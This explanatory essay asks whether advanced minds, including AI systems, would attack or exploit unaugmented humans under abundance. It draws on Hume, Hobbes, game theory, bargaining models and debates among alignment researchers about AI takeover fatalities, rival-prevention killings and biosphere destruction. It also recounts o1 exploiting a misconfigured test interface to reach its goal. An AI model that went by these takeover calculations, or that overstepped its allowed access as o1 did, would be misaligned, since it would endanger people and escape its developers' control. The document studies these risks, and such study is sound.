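# Would advanced minds in a post-scarcity society have reason to attack or exploit unaugmented humans?

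## The question and how it arose

Since at least the 1990s, writers on human enhancement and artificial intelligence have asked whether beings far more capable than present-day people would leave them in peace. Such a being might be a person with altered genes or brain implants, an upload (a human mind running as software on a computer) or an artificial intelligence. Here, "advanced mind" means any of these, and "baseline human" means a person without technological enhancement of mind or body.

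The question changes if goods are abundant as well. In a post-scarcity society, ordinary material wants cost almost nothing to meet, although land, energy and matter remain finite. Nobody would need to rob anyone for food or shelter, but the strong might still have other reasons to prey on the weak. Whether they do depends on what an advanced mind would gain and lose by predation, meaning taking from others by force or threat. This question about incentives is separate from the problem of how to give an artificial intelligence good values, except where an incentive depends on what a mind wants.

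### The dispute over posthumans

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to end ageing and to extend human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. In July 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Let's work on the FAQ!* (1998), sent the members of a transhumanist mailing list 28 preliminary questions and objections, to begin a reference document for the movement. In his draft of one part, he asked how posthumans or superintelligent machines would treat unaugmented humans, and answered that their behaviour was difficult to predict and that he hoped for tolerance and respect. Another contributor, Kathryn Aegis (1998), thought this part particularly important because it dealt with people's fears about transhumanist ideas more than any other part did. When he announced the finished text in *The FAQ is completed!* (1999), Bostrom conceded that many of the questions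 were really objections, and that some of these pointed to genuine problems.

Three American legal scholars, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), soon put this fear much more bluntly in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, which proposed an international treaty against human reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic modification. They reasoned that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children, and that success would produce a new species or subspecies, the posthuman. Posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary humans, seeing the danger, might kill the posthumans first. The treaty's draft preamble warns that a new human species could easily lead to genocide or slavery, and Annas and colleagues classed species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

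In that passage they asserted the step from superiority to slaughter without arguing for it. Their support for it comes earlier in the article, in their account of human rights. On this account, people hold rights as members of a single species, and recognizing a common humanity is why people everywhere are reluctant to concede that the powerful may kill or imprison the rest. If technology splits the species, that reason no longer applies. The prediction therefore depends on the claim that a sense of sameness is what protects the weak.

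By version 2.1, the Transhumanist FAQ included a question (3.9) about whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would "pose a threat" to humans who aren't augmented. Bostrom (2003) used the phrase about slavery and slaughter in his answer without naming its source. He wrote that there is always a risk that one group will decide another deserves such treatment, and that modern societies counter this risk with laws and with institutions that have the power to enforce them. Because these institutions already cover people of very unequal strength, health and intelligence, he argued, adding some enhanced people would not necessarily bring genocide or enslavement. He also doubted that two separate species would form. He thought a continuum of differently modified people, overlapping with the unmodified, was more likely than a pact of "the enhanced" against "the naturals", and noted that the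 tallest 90 percent of a population do not gang up on the shortest tenth. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom 2005) quoted Annas and colleagues by name and gave much the same reply, often in the same words.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama objected that enhancement would undermine equal rights by altering a shared human essence. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, answered that liberal democracies treat people as equal under the law without assuming they are equal in capacity. Reason's *Transhumanism*, a magazine article directed at both Fukuyama and Annas and colleagues, also relies on liberal law. But it concedes that through most of history, technologically superior groups usually wiped out less advanced peoples, and that liberal institutions have restrained this only as they have spread and grown stronger. If so, the restraint is recent, and the article offers only a suspicion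 that it will continue.

Law restrains a strong man because the police, together, are stronger, but Bostrom stopped appealing to institutions when he considered a single being, or a small group, capable of taking over the planet. He wrote that the maker of such a being would be obliged to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal. This advice about values leaves open what such a being would have reason to do if its makers gave it some other goal, which is the case in which baseline humans would be most exposed.

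The dispute continues. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, the current version of the FAQ, still includes the question. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, cites Annas and colleagues for the view that genetic enhancement endangers the human species.

### Hume on abundance and on weakness

Neither side relied much on abundance in its argument. Bostrom forecast in the same FAQ that molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom, could supply abundant resources for everybody, but his answer on safety does not depend on this. One has to go back to the third section of David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) for an argument that connects abundance with peace.

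In *Of Justice*, Hume argued that justice, by which he chiefly meant the rules of property and promises, arises solely from its usefulness to the public. He tested this claim by imagining that nature gave everyone, without work or uncertainty, whatever the greediest appetite could want. He thought every other social virtue would flourish, but nobody would have conceived of justice. People would have no reason to call an object their own if they could immediately replace it with one just as good whenever someone seized it. Air and water are already this plentiful in most places, and people leave them in common. Some countries where water is scarce and land is plentiful have had property in water but not in land. Extreme want also suspends the rules, as when shipwreck survivors seize whatever will keep them alive. On Hume's account, justice applies between these extremes, when goods are limited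 but work can increase them.

Hume's argument does not show that people would be safe amid abundance, though he did not need it to. In the happy state he imagines, seizing someone's goods does no injury because an equal replacement is always within reach. This is true of fruit and spring water, but not of a person's life or liberty, and it is doubtful for a particular home. Abundance therefore removes a motive for theft but does not protect a person whom someone wants to kill or command.

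A few pages later Hume imagined a second case, which fits unaugmented humans uncomfortably well. In it, a rational species lives among us but is so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment, however much we provoked it. Hume concluded that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could hold no property against us. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us. Justice would have no use here because the strong would suffer no inconvenience from doing as they liked.

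Hume wrote that humans stand in this relation to animals. Europeans' superiority over American Indians, he added, had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation, and they had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The last phrase matters most, because humanity was the only protection Hume had left to the weak. His example of women is more hopeful. Men, when united, are physically strong enough to maintain their tyranny in every country, but this kind of dominance depends on their staying united, and women are commonly able to break up the alliance and win a share of the rights of society.

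In a post-scarcity society with advanced minds, both of Hume's suppositions could hold at once. Abundance would weaken the motive to take from others, while the gap in power would remove the restraint on doing so. Much then depends on how closely unaugmented humans resemble the creatures Hume imagined, who could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. People who could still do some damage, withhold something of value or find a powerful ally would not fit that description.

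### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes listed three principal causes of quarrel in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. They were competition, diffidence (an old word for distrust) and glory, which lead people to invade others for gain, safety and reputation respectively.

Two people compete when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. Abundance makes this less common, because both can usually have what they want.

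Fear is a separate motive for attack. Hobbes argued that someone who distrusts a neighbour has no more reasonable way to be secure than anticipation, which means mastering others by force or trickery until no remaining power is great enough to endanger him. This reasoning does not depend on what the neighbour owns, and a rich neighbour may be more dangerous than a poor one. Hobbes added that a few people who enjoy conquest for its own sake can force the rest to expand too, since those who only defended themselves would not last long. The pre-emptive strike that Annas and colleagues expected from ordinary humans is anticipation in Hobbes's sense.

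Glory concerns standing. People fight over trifles, "a word, a smile, a different opinion", because they see them as signs of contempt. No quantity of goods can settle such a quarrel, because this sort of esteem is largely a positional good, valued for having more of it than others do. The contempt that Annas and colleagues attributed to posthumans is closer to this cause than to competition, so the end of scarcity would not undermine their prediction.

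All of this assumes that people are roughly equal, which advanced minds would put in doubt. Hobbes based the assumption on the claim that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others, which he called confederacy. If that stopped being true, an advanced mind would have little to fear from baseline humans, so it would have less reason to attack them for its own safety. But it would also risk little by attacking them, unless they could still form a confederacy, for instance by allying with one advanced mind against another.

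### Three kinds of harm, and the difference between motive and power

The phrase "slavery or slaughter" covers two threats with different causes. An attack kills, disables or dispossesses others by force. Exploitation leaves them alive and extracts labour, property or obedience through coercion, deceit or one-sided bargaining power. Exploitation makes sense only if the victims have something worth extracting over time, whereas occupying useful land or looking dangerous may be enough to provoke an attack. If unaugmented humans became useless as workers, that would protect them from enslavement but also remove one reason to keep them alive.

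Side-effect harm is damage that someone does in pursuit of another aim, without wishing to hurt or rob anybody. For example, an advanced mind might cover a region with machinery whose waste heat makes it uninhabitable. Hume and Hobbes wrote about people who covet, fear or despise one another, so their arguments have little bearing on this case. The outcome depends on how much the mind would have to give up to avoid the damage and whether it has any reason to do so.

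Having the power to harm others also does not imply having a motive, or vice versa. The tallest 90 percent of people have the power to enslave the rest but do not try, and many people with a motive for murder lack the means. Annas and colleagues inferred hostility from superiority, as though a gap in power supplied the motive. People who argue from abundance make the reverse mistake when they assume that someone with no motive for theft has no motive for any kind of harm.

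### The attack condition

A simple inequality keeps these considerations apart. Attack pays when

p·G + F > C + T + R

with every amount in the same unit, namely whatever the attacker itself values.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the attacker's chance of success, from 0 to 1 |
| G | what it gains if it succeeds |
| F | the value of the threat it removes, allowing for the chance of failure |
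| C | the cost of fighting |
| T | the value of the trade it gives up |
| R | the standing it loses with others |

The argument from abundance concerns G. Models of bargaining and conflict concern C and F, models of trade concern T, and models of reputation concern R. The argument from shared property law concerns both p and C, because third parties would side with the victim.

Some invented numbers show that attack can become worthwhile even as abundance reduces the gain, if the attacker's losses fall further. Let p be 0.9, G 10 and F 1, so that the left side is 10. With C at 2, T at 3 and R at 6, the right side is 11, and attack is not worthwhile. If goods then become abundant and G falls to 1, the left side falls to 1.9. But the same technology may make human labour almost worthless to the attacker and human resistance almost harmless. If T and C both fall to 0.1 as a result, only R still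 deters attack. If there are also no onlookers whose opinion matters, R falls to 0 and the right side to 0.2, so attack is worthwhile even for a very small gain. This would be true even if baseline humans posed no threat, since the left side would still be 0.9.

The inequality compares attack only with leaving the other side alone. The attacker may do better by bargaining than by doing either, which is the starting point for bargaining models of war. The terms of the inequality are different for exploitation, because the gain arrives year by year, the exploiter must spend resources guarding the victims, and some of the trade continues under force. The inequality doesn't cover harm caused as a side effect, because nobody decides to attack.

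Because several of the terms depend on what others will do, the theoretical arguments use equilibrium, a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. An equilibrium is not necessarily good or fair.

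Hobbes's anticipation is an example. Two parties can each hold back or strike. If both hold back, each gets 10. If one strikes while the other holds back, the striker gets 7 and the victim 0. If both strike, each gets 3. Mutual peace and mutual war are both equilibria, since a party that broke the peace alone would drop from 10 to 7, and one that stopped fighting alone would drop from 3 to 0. Both parties prefer peace and neither covets anything the other has, but on these numbers, a party that thinks the chance of being struck is above one half does better by striking.

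## Does abundance remove the gain from taking?

The strongest form of the argument from abundance is that what unaugmented humans own would be so small a share of an advanced civilization's wealth that nobody would bother to take it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports that the physicist Frank Tipler has claimed powerful agents would leave humanity in peace because resources are so plentiful.

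Sunlight gives a sense of the scale. The Sun shines equally in every direction, so at Earth's distance d its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of that light with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. The share it intercepts is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and orbits 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. A civilization that captured all of that output would have about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth.

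A share this small makes G in the attack condition tiny, but abundance can shrink the attacker's losses too.

### Diminishing marginal utility

People who argue from abundance often add that the rich value further goods less. Marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit of something, usually falls as a person acquires more. A loaf of bread matters much less to someone who has a hundred than to someone who has none. On this reasoning, a mind with millions of times human wealth would gain almost nothing from human property.

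However, an attack also uses up goods, such as energy and machines, and these matter less to a rich attacker as well. Suppose a mind with wealth W expects to win goods worth g and to use up goods worth c. If both are small compared with W, its utility changes by approximately

u′(W) × (g − c)

where u′(W) is the marginal utility of wealth. As long as u′(W) is above zero, the attack pays whenever g exceeds c, however rich the mind is. Wealth scales down the gain and the material cost by the same factor.

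The table gives an invented example in which utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics. The attacker wins 10 units of goods and uses up 4.

| Attacker's wealth | Utility gained | Utility used up | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000010 | 0.000004 | 0.000006 |

Both minds come out ahead when only wealth is counted, but an attack can also harm the attacker in other ways. If scruples or lost standing subtract 0.001 on the same scale, the poorer mind still attacks and the richer one does not. A risk of death works the same way, since a rich mind has at least as much to live for as a poor one, although a mind that keeps backup copies of itself may run little risk. Lost trade works differently because it consists mostly of goods, so the loss shrinks along with the gain.

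Hobbes's motives of fear and glory do not weaken as goods become plentiful, while the resources used to act on them matter less and less. Marginal utility also need not fall as an agent gets more of what it wants. In Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the billionth paperclip is worth as much to the AI as the first.

### Taking in order of strength

If marginal utility falls to zero, a mind is sated and has no use for anything more. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which only satiation protects the weak. Everyone knows how strong everyone else is, a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one has, and using force consumes no resources. Each agent has preferences over goods and a limit on how much it can consume. In a jungle equilibrium, no agent wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker agent. Such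 an equilibrium results if the strongest agent takes its favourite bundle, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down to the weakest.

Suppose there are 100 units of energy, three strong minds, and baseline humans who are weaker than any of them. If each mind wants only 30 units, the three take 90 and leave ten for the humans. If the minds' wants have no limit, the strongest takes all 100 and leaves nothing for the humans or the other two minds. Even in the first case, the humans would lose everything if each mind's limit rose to 33⅓ units, or if a fourth mind arrived with a limit of 30.

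The humans also choose last. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, agents pick houses in order of strength, so the weakest gets the house nobody else wanted. Advanced minds could therefore leave humans plenty of matter and energy elsewhere and still take Earth, if one of them preferred it.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, under standard assumptions, the equilibrium is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. This kind of efficiency doesn't protect the humans, because an outcome in which the strongest mind takes everything is also efficient.

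Satiation protects the weak less if the model's limits on consumption are unrealistic. Piccione and Rubinstein defended the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. But they agreed that a bounded desire for wealth is implausible, since people also want it for status, display and influence over collective decisions, and they left those motives out of the model. The physical limits look weaker still for a mind that runs on computers and can always use more of them. On the other hand, the jungle model assumes that the strong lose nothing by using force, which makes it harsher than a world in which the weak can harm an attacker.

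### When an agent leaves a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked when an agent that pursues a goal would leave part of the world untouched. They modeled the universe as a set of regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions require resources, such as energy, matter or technology, and some produce them. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. If it values every state of a region equally, it acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

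They proved three theorems about this agent, all concerning operations that return everything they use and produce something extra. A solar panel, for example, eventually generates more energy than it took to make.

- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and its best plan leaves enough spare resources to run such an operation there. Then at least one equally good plan includes taking resources from the region.
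- If those resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes taking them.
- This remains true of an agent that cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states.

An agent therefore leaves a region alone only if extraction would use at least as many resources as it yields, if the agent has no use for the surplus, or if the agent cares enough about the region to give the surplus up.

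A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows that an agent can care about a region and still destroy what humans value there. Each region is a string of bits, and a bit can be 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and gives more weight to some regions than to others. If it gives no weight to the region where humans live, and enough 0s remain elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits except perhaps one. If it does give that region weight, it burns some of the bits or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 is left, so humans who liked the pattern 0110 lose it in both cases.

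Humans would not be safe from an indifferent agent just because far more energy is available elsewhere, since the agent could take that energy and the biosphere's too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter there holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy, or about ten days of sunlight. To show that the agent would ignore the biosphere, one would have to show that harvesting it uses more resources than it yields. They thought this implausible, given how readily humans have made a surplus from it.

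The theorems show less than this application suggests. "Taking resources" covers peaceful trade as well as seizure, and the agent in the model will trade when trade yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent can always find the best plan, which no real agent can do, and that the model accounts for other agents only by assuming that this agent can predict the results of its own actions. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad counts their work among several attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) analyzes the general claim formally and concludes that it contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction.

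### The Sun and seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument without theorems in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering a claim by some effective accelerationists, who favour developing AI as fast as possible, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence building a Dyson shell, a structure of solar collectors that encloses the Sun. If it left a hole for Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to.

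Yudkowsky argues that being rich enough to give something away is not a reason to do so. He adds that a superintelligence that did want to keep people alive would not need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Roughly that much sunlight falls on one square metre of land per person, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure, before losses in turning light into food.

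So size alone would not save Earth. But it determines how much a mind would give up by sparing Earth, and that may decide what the mind does if it cares about humans only slightly.

Yudkowsky also had to explain why any mind would want all of the sunlight. One of his answers was that a company whose AI did very little would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also pointed to OpenAI's 2024 model o1. During a computer security test, the server that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test and used it to launch a new copy of the server that output the secret text o1 had to find. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that training on hard problems produces tenacity. But tenacity at an assigned task does not amount to an unlimited appetite for energy, and o1 stopped once it had the text. His commercial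 argument is stronger because it requires only one builder, among many, to make a mind that keeps seeking more energy.

The essay drew many objections when it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Several commenters noted that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the analogy. Another objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. In this commenter's alternative analogy, Arnault seizes a company that earns its founder $77 a year and makes it enormously profitable, and the founder then asks him for $77 a year to live on. Defenders of the essay answered that Arnault chooses his own causes and has no reason to choose any particular stranger. They also said that Yudkowsky meant only to refute the claim that an uncaring superintelligence would spare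 Earth. This last defence is fair, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would care at least a little.

### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks this is the main point in dispute. He was replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that a wholly indifferent AI would destroy humanity for the energy in the biosphere and the Sun. Christiano guessed that killing humans would add between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion to such an AI's resources, so even a very weak preference for keeping humans alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources, he noted, is about $100 a year, and people would spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well.

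Most of an AI's loss from sparing humans would come from delay. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's industrial growth by about a month. Distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach as the universe expands, but this happens over billions of years, so a civilization that starts a month late loses only a tiny fraction of what it could have had.

Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which considers what happens if AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He thought that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources these systems could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. He put the chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive at about 85 percent,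 either because they cared or because some other power would reward them for it. He lowered this to about 70 percent to allow for cases in which a slight motive isn't enough. Greenblatt described his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and a commenter who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that the systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

These estimates are compatible with the theorem about agents that care. If taking from the human region adds only a billionth to what an agent can achieve elsewhere, then caring about that region by slightly more than a billionth is enough to stop the agent from taking. But the Bit Universe shows that the agent must also care about the right thing, and Soares's answer to Christiano depends on this.

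Soares said his post concerned only complete indifference, but he doubted that slight caring would save anyone. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to satisfy that preference in whatever way suited it best, perhaps by making an optimized facsimile of humanity. He compared this to humans who set out to preserve the natural environment but might alter it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals. Yudkowsky and Soares later took the same position in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that most of the ways an AI's preferences could be slightly human-like do not give humanity a slightly nice future.

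The two sides disagree mainly about what a mind would care about. A trillionth of its resources would be ample to let the people now living go on living as they choose, but it would do them no good if the mind wanted smiling replicas instead. Soares is right that many preferences involving humans would not protect actual ones. However, Christiano's argument needs only one protective preference among the many that a complicated mind might have, and actual humans have the advantage of already existing. Nobody has observed such a mind, so confidence on either side seems premature.

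Slight preferences can also be hostile. One LessWrong commenter asked why a mind with a trillionth of a preference for kindness would not also have a trillionth of a preference for seeing its enemies suffer, or for holding arbitrary power over others. Christiano had conceded that a tiny preference could be either kind or hostile. Greenblatt thought an active wish to kill humans was unlikely, and put the chance that it would cause extinction at 4 percent.

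Finally, a mind may be unwilling to give up even a trivial share of all resources to keep humans alive. Another commenter observed that in an economy that is taking Earth apart for materials, breathable air and a protected habitat would be expensive artefacts, and an AI that valued a person's survival at one dollar would not buy them. Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose a mind's discount factor, the weight it gives to next year relative to this year, is 0.95. It would then lose about 0.4 percent of everything it values by waiting a month, which is roughly four million times the billionth that Greenblatt had in mind.

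### What makes goods scarce again

All these estimates assume that advanced minds have far more than they need. Uploads and artificial intelligences could end that surplus by copying themselves, because making a copy takes only as long as building the hardware to run it.

A population of such minds that used all the sunlight falling on Earth could double only about 31 times before it used the Sun's whole output. That output is about 2.2 billion times the sunlight falling on Earth, and 2³¹ is about 2.1 billion. If the population doubled every year, this would take 31 years. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, which is closer to the human pace, it would take a little over two thousand years. Halving the energy each mind uses would allow only one more doubling.

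Restraint by most of the minds would not change this much. If only one mind in a billion copied itself, its descendants would need about 30 more doublings to reach the same limit, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. With yearly doubling, that would delay the limit by about 30 years. In the jungle model, each mind may be sated at 30 units, but the number of minds keeps rising until nothing remains for the humans. Only limits on copying, or protection of existing holdings against newcomers, would prevent this.

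Growth beyond the solar system would relieve the shortage only slowly. The essay *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the nearest other star is about 4.25 light-years away. A population that doubled every year would want more than sixteen times the Sun's output by the time its first ships reached that star, even travelling at almost the speed of light. No civilization can spread faster than light, so the volume it reaches grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow it.

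Positional goods such as rank stay scarce even when material goods are abundant. If minds compete for rank through the energy or territory they control, human property could matter more than its size suggests. Two rivals with almost equal holdings might each want Earth's small share because it would put its owner ahead. Earth might also confer rank because a civilization has only one original home. Its owner might therefore treasure it and the people on it, or a rival might try to seize it before anything else.

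Advanced minds would also have to get through the period before abundance, when they might be only moderately stronger than humans and short of energy, hardware and security. Christiano thought that weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover, for example to carry out threats or because they had no other sure way to make humans harmless. Soares argued that even a much stronger AI would have a reason to remove humanity, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. Another participant in the discussion replied that by then the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human for a negligible share of its resources. If Soares and this participant are both right, the danger of an AI attacking humans to prevent a rival is greatest early on, when guarding them would still take a large share of its resources.

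Competition between AI systems makes the early period worse for humans. Suppose two systems start at the same size and double their industry every ten days. If one stops for a month to protect humans, it misses three doublings and ends up an eighth the size of its rival. That could destroy it, even though a month's delay loses a civilization less than a billionth of its resources in the long run. Greenblatt listed an industrial race among AI systems that cannot coordinate as one of the cases in which slight kindness fails. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover.

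### Harm from industry

In a race of this kind, humans might die even if no one wanted their property or their deaths. Christiano thought the by-products of rapid industry, which could ruin Earth's climate, were a more plausible danger than a Dyson shell. Greenblatt mentioned boiling oceans and the biosphere being dismantled for material.

An industry on Earth's surface that is insignificant by the standards of an advanced civilization could make the planet uninhabitable through waste heat alone. Nearly all the energy that machinery uses ends up as heat, which a planet has to radiate into space, and a planet's absolute temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the heat it radiates. If machinery on Earth released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the absolute temperature would rise by about 19 percent, or roughly 50 degrees Celsius. That machinery would use energy equal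 to less than 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

A mind will avoid this kind of harm if it values avoiding it more than the least it would have to give up to do so. It could build its industry in space, or grow more slowly for a while. But the way of keeping people alive that requires the least sacrifice may not be one they would choose. Greenblatt noted that a slight motive might lead an AI to put humans in a shelter, or to scan their brains and run them as uploads, while it destroyed the biosphere. Satiation does not prevent side-effect harm either. Piccione observed in his closing remarks on the jungle model that a strong agent may have several ways to produce everything it wants, and no reason to pick the one that leaves the most for the weak.

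Greenblatt estimated that if an AI takeover occurred, industrial expansion would have about a 25 percent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity and a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. Including other causes, he put the chance of extinction at 25 percent and the average share of people killed, across the outcomes he considered, at about half. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objected that people would fight back if machines were making their planet uninhabitable, so he thought either relatively few would die or everyone would. If he is right, even an AI that began with no wish to harm anyone would soon have to decide whether to fight, and that decision would depend on how much it would lose by fighting and whether the two sides could reach a bargain instead.

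## Models of bargaining and the cost of conflict

Both sides lose something by fighting, so even enemies have a reason to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars still happen. Two governments in a dispute could agree on a division that reflects their chances in a war, and save the lives and property that the war would destroy. To explain a war, one therefore has to say what prevented a deal, as well as what one side wanted from the other.

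In Fearon's illustration, two parties can agree on how to divide $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less. The bargaining range consists of the splits that are better for both than fighting, in which each gets between $31 and $69.

More generally, let the disputed goods be worth 1, and let A win a war with probability p. If war costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, the bargaining range for A's share runs from

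p − a to p + b

As long as war costs either side anything, some division in this range is better for both.

The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the goods can be divided. Fearon doubted that many disputes involve indivisible goods, because a party that gives way on one issue can be compensated on another. He also noted that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. *Causes of War*, a survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), mentions the objection that the loser of a lottery may refuse to respect the result. Earth could be hard to divide if advanced minds prized it as civilization's original home, although they could still share access to it.

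Fearon measured the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so a war over something of little value has high costs even if it does little damage. The argument from abundance therefore fits the model. If a mind cares so little about human property that its cost of fighting, a, exceeds its probability of winning, p, it would rather leave the humans everything than fight, and its threats are not credible. But a mind that can fight at almost no cost can make credible threats even over very small prizes.

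### When one side is far stronger

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with different goals. In his version, war destroys part of the prize and the winner takes the rest. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 20 percent of the prize, each can expect 40 percent of the original prize on average (0.5 × 0.8). Any deal that gives each side between 40 and 60 percent is therefore better for both than war.

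The bargaining range looks very different if one side is almost certain to win and the war does little damage.

| Stronger side's chance | Prize destroyed | War is worth to the stronger side | War is worth to the weaker side | Weaker side's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal sides) | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40–60% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1–2% |

In the second row the model still predicts peace, since there are divisions that both sides prefer to war. But the stronger side still preys on the weaker one by threat. The weaker side gives up at least 98 percent of the prize because the other side could take it by force.

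How bad this would be for humans depends on what is in dispute. One percent of the Sun's output is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But one percent of Earth's land is about the size of Mongolia, and two percent is slightly larger than Argentina. Eight billion people living on one to two percent of the land would have a density of roughly 2,700 to 5,400 per square kilometre.

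Goldstein's d covers only the part of the prize that the fighting destroys. Fearon's costs can include anything the attacker would lose, and the most B can get is 1 − p + a, its own chance of winning plus the attacker's cost. If an attack would also lose the stronger side trade and standing worth 30 percent of the prize, humans with a 1 percent chance of victory could get up to about 32 percent. They might get much less, since the least they would accept is 1 − p − b, which falls to zero if they would lose a lot in a war. The prediction of near-total concession therefore applies to minds that have little to lose by fighting, and the models of trade and reputation bear on whether advanced minds would be like that.

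Goldstein restricted his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He wrote that strategic models do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the cost of conflict shrinks as the gap in power grows. In his model, the bargaining range, meaning the set of deals both sides prefer to war, is exactly as wide as the fraction of the prize that war would destroy, so it shrinks toward zero as war becomes less destructive. The model also leaves out the effort of negotiating and enforcing a deal. If war would destroy a thousandth of the prize and policing an agreement would use up two thousandths, the stronger side does better by attacking. The model therefore fits a period in which advanced minds are only moderately stronger than humans, and it gives much less reason to expect peace after that.

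### Misjudged strength

A bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, if each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. In Goldstein's version, there is no acceptable deal if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 ÷ (1 − d).

If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, bargaining fails only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25, so both can be quite overconfident and still reach a deal. If war destroys only 1 percent, the threshold falls to just over 1.01. Suppose an advanced mind correctly puts its chance at 99 percent, while the humans put theirs at 3 percent instead of the true 1 percent. The humans will insist on almost 3 percent of the prize, but the mind will concede at most 2 percent, so an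 error of two percentage points leads to war.

Goldstein expects such errors to be common. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not translate into odds of winning a war, no war between humans and AI has happened, and developers have little insight into how the systems they train pursue goals. He considers the objection that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and so could still agree on the odds. He replies that humans and AI systems may analyze evidence differently, and that people who assume AI will always be docile may think they cannot lose. The second point explains human overconfidence better than it explains an error by the AI, but an error by one side is enough to prevent a deal.

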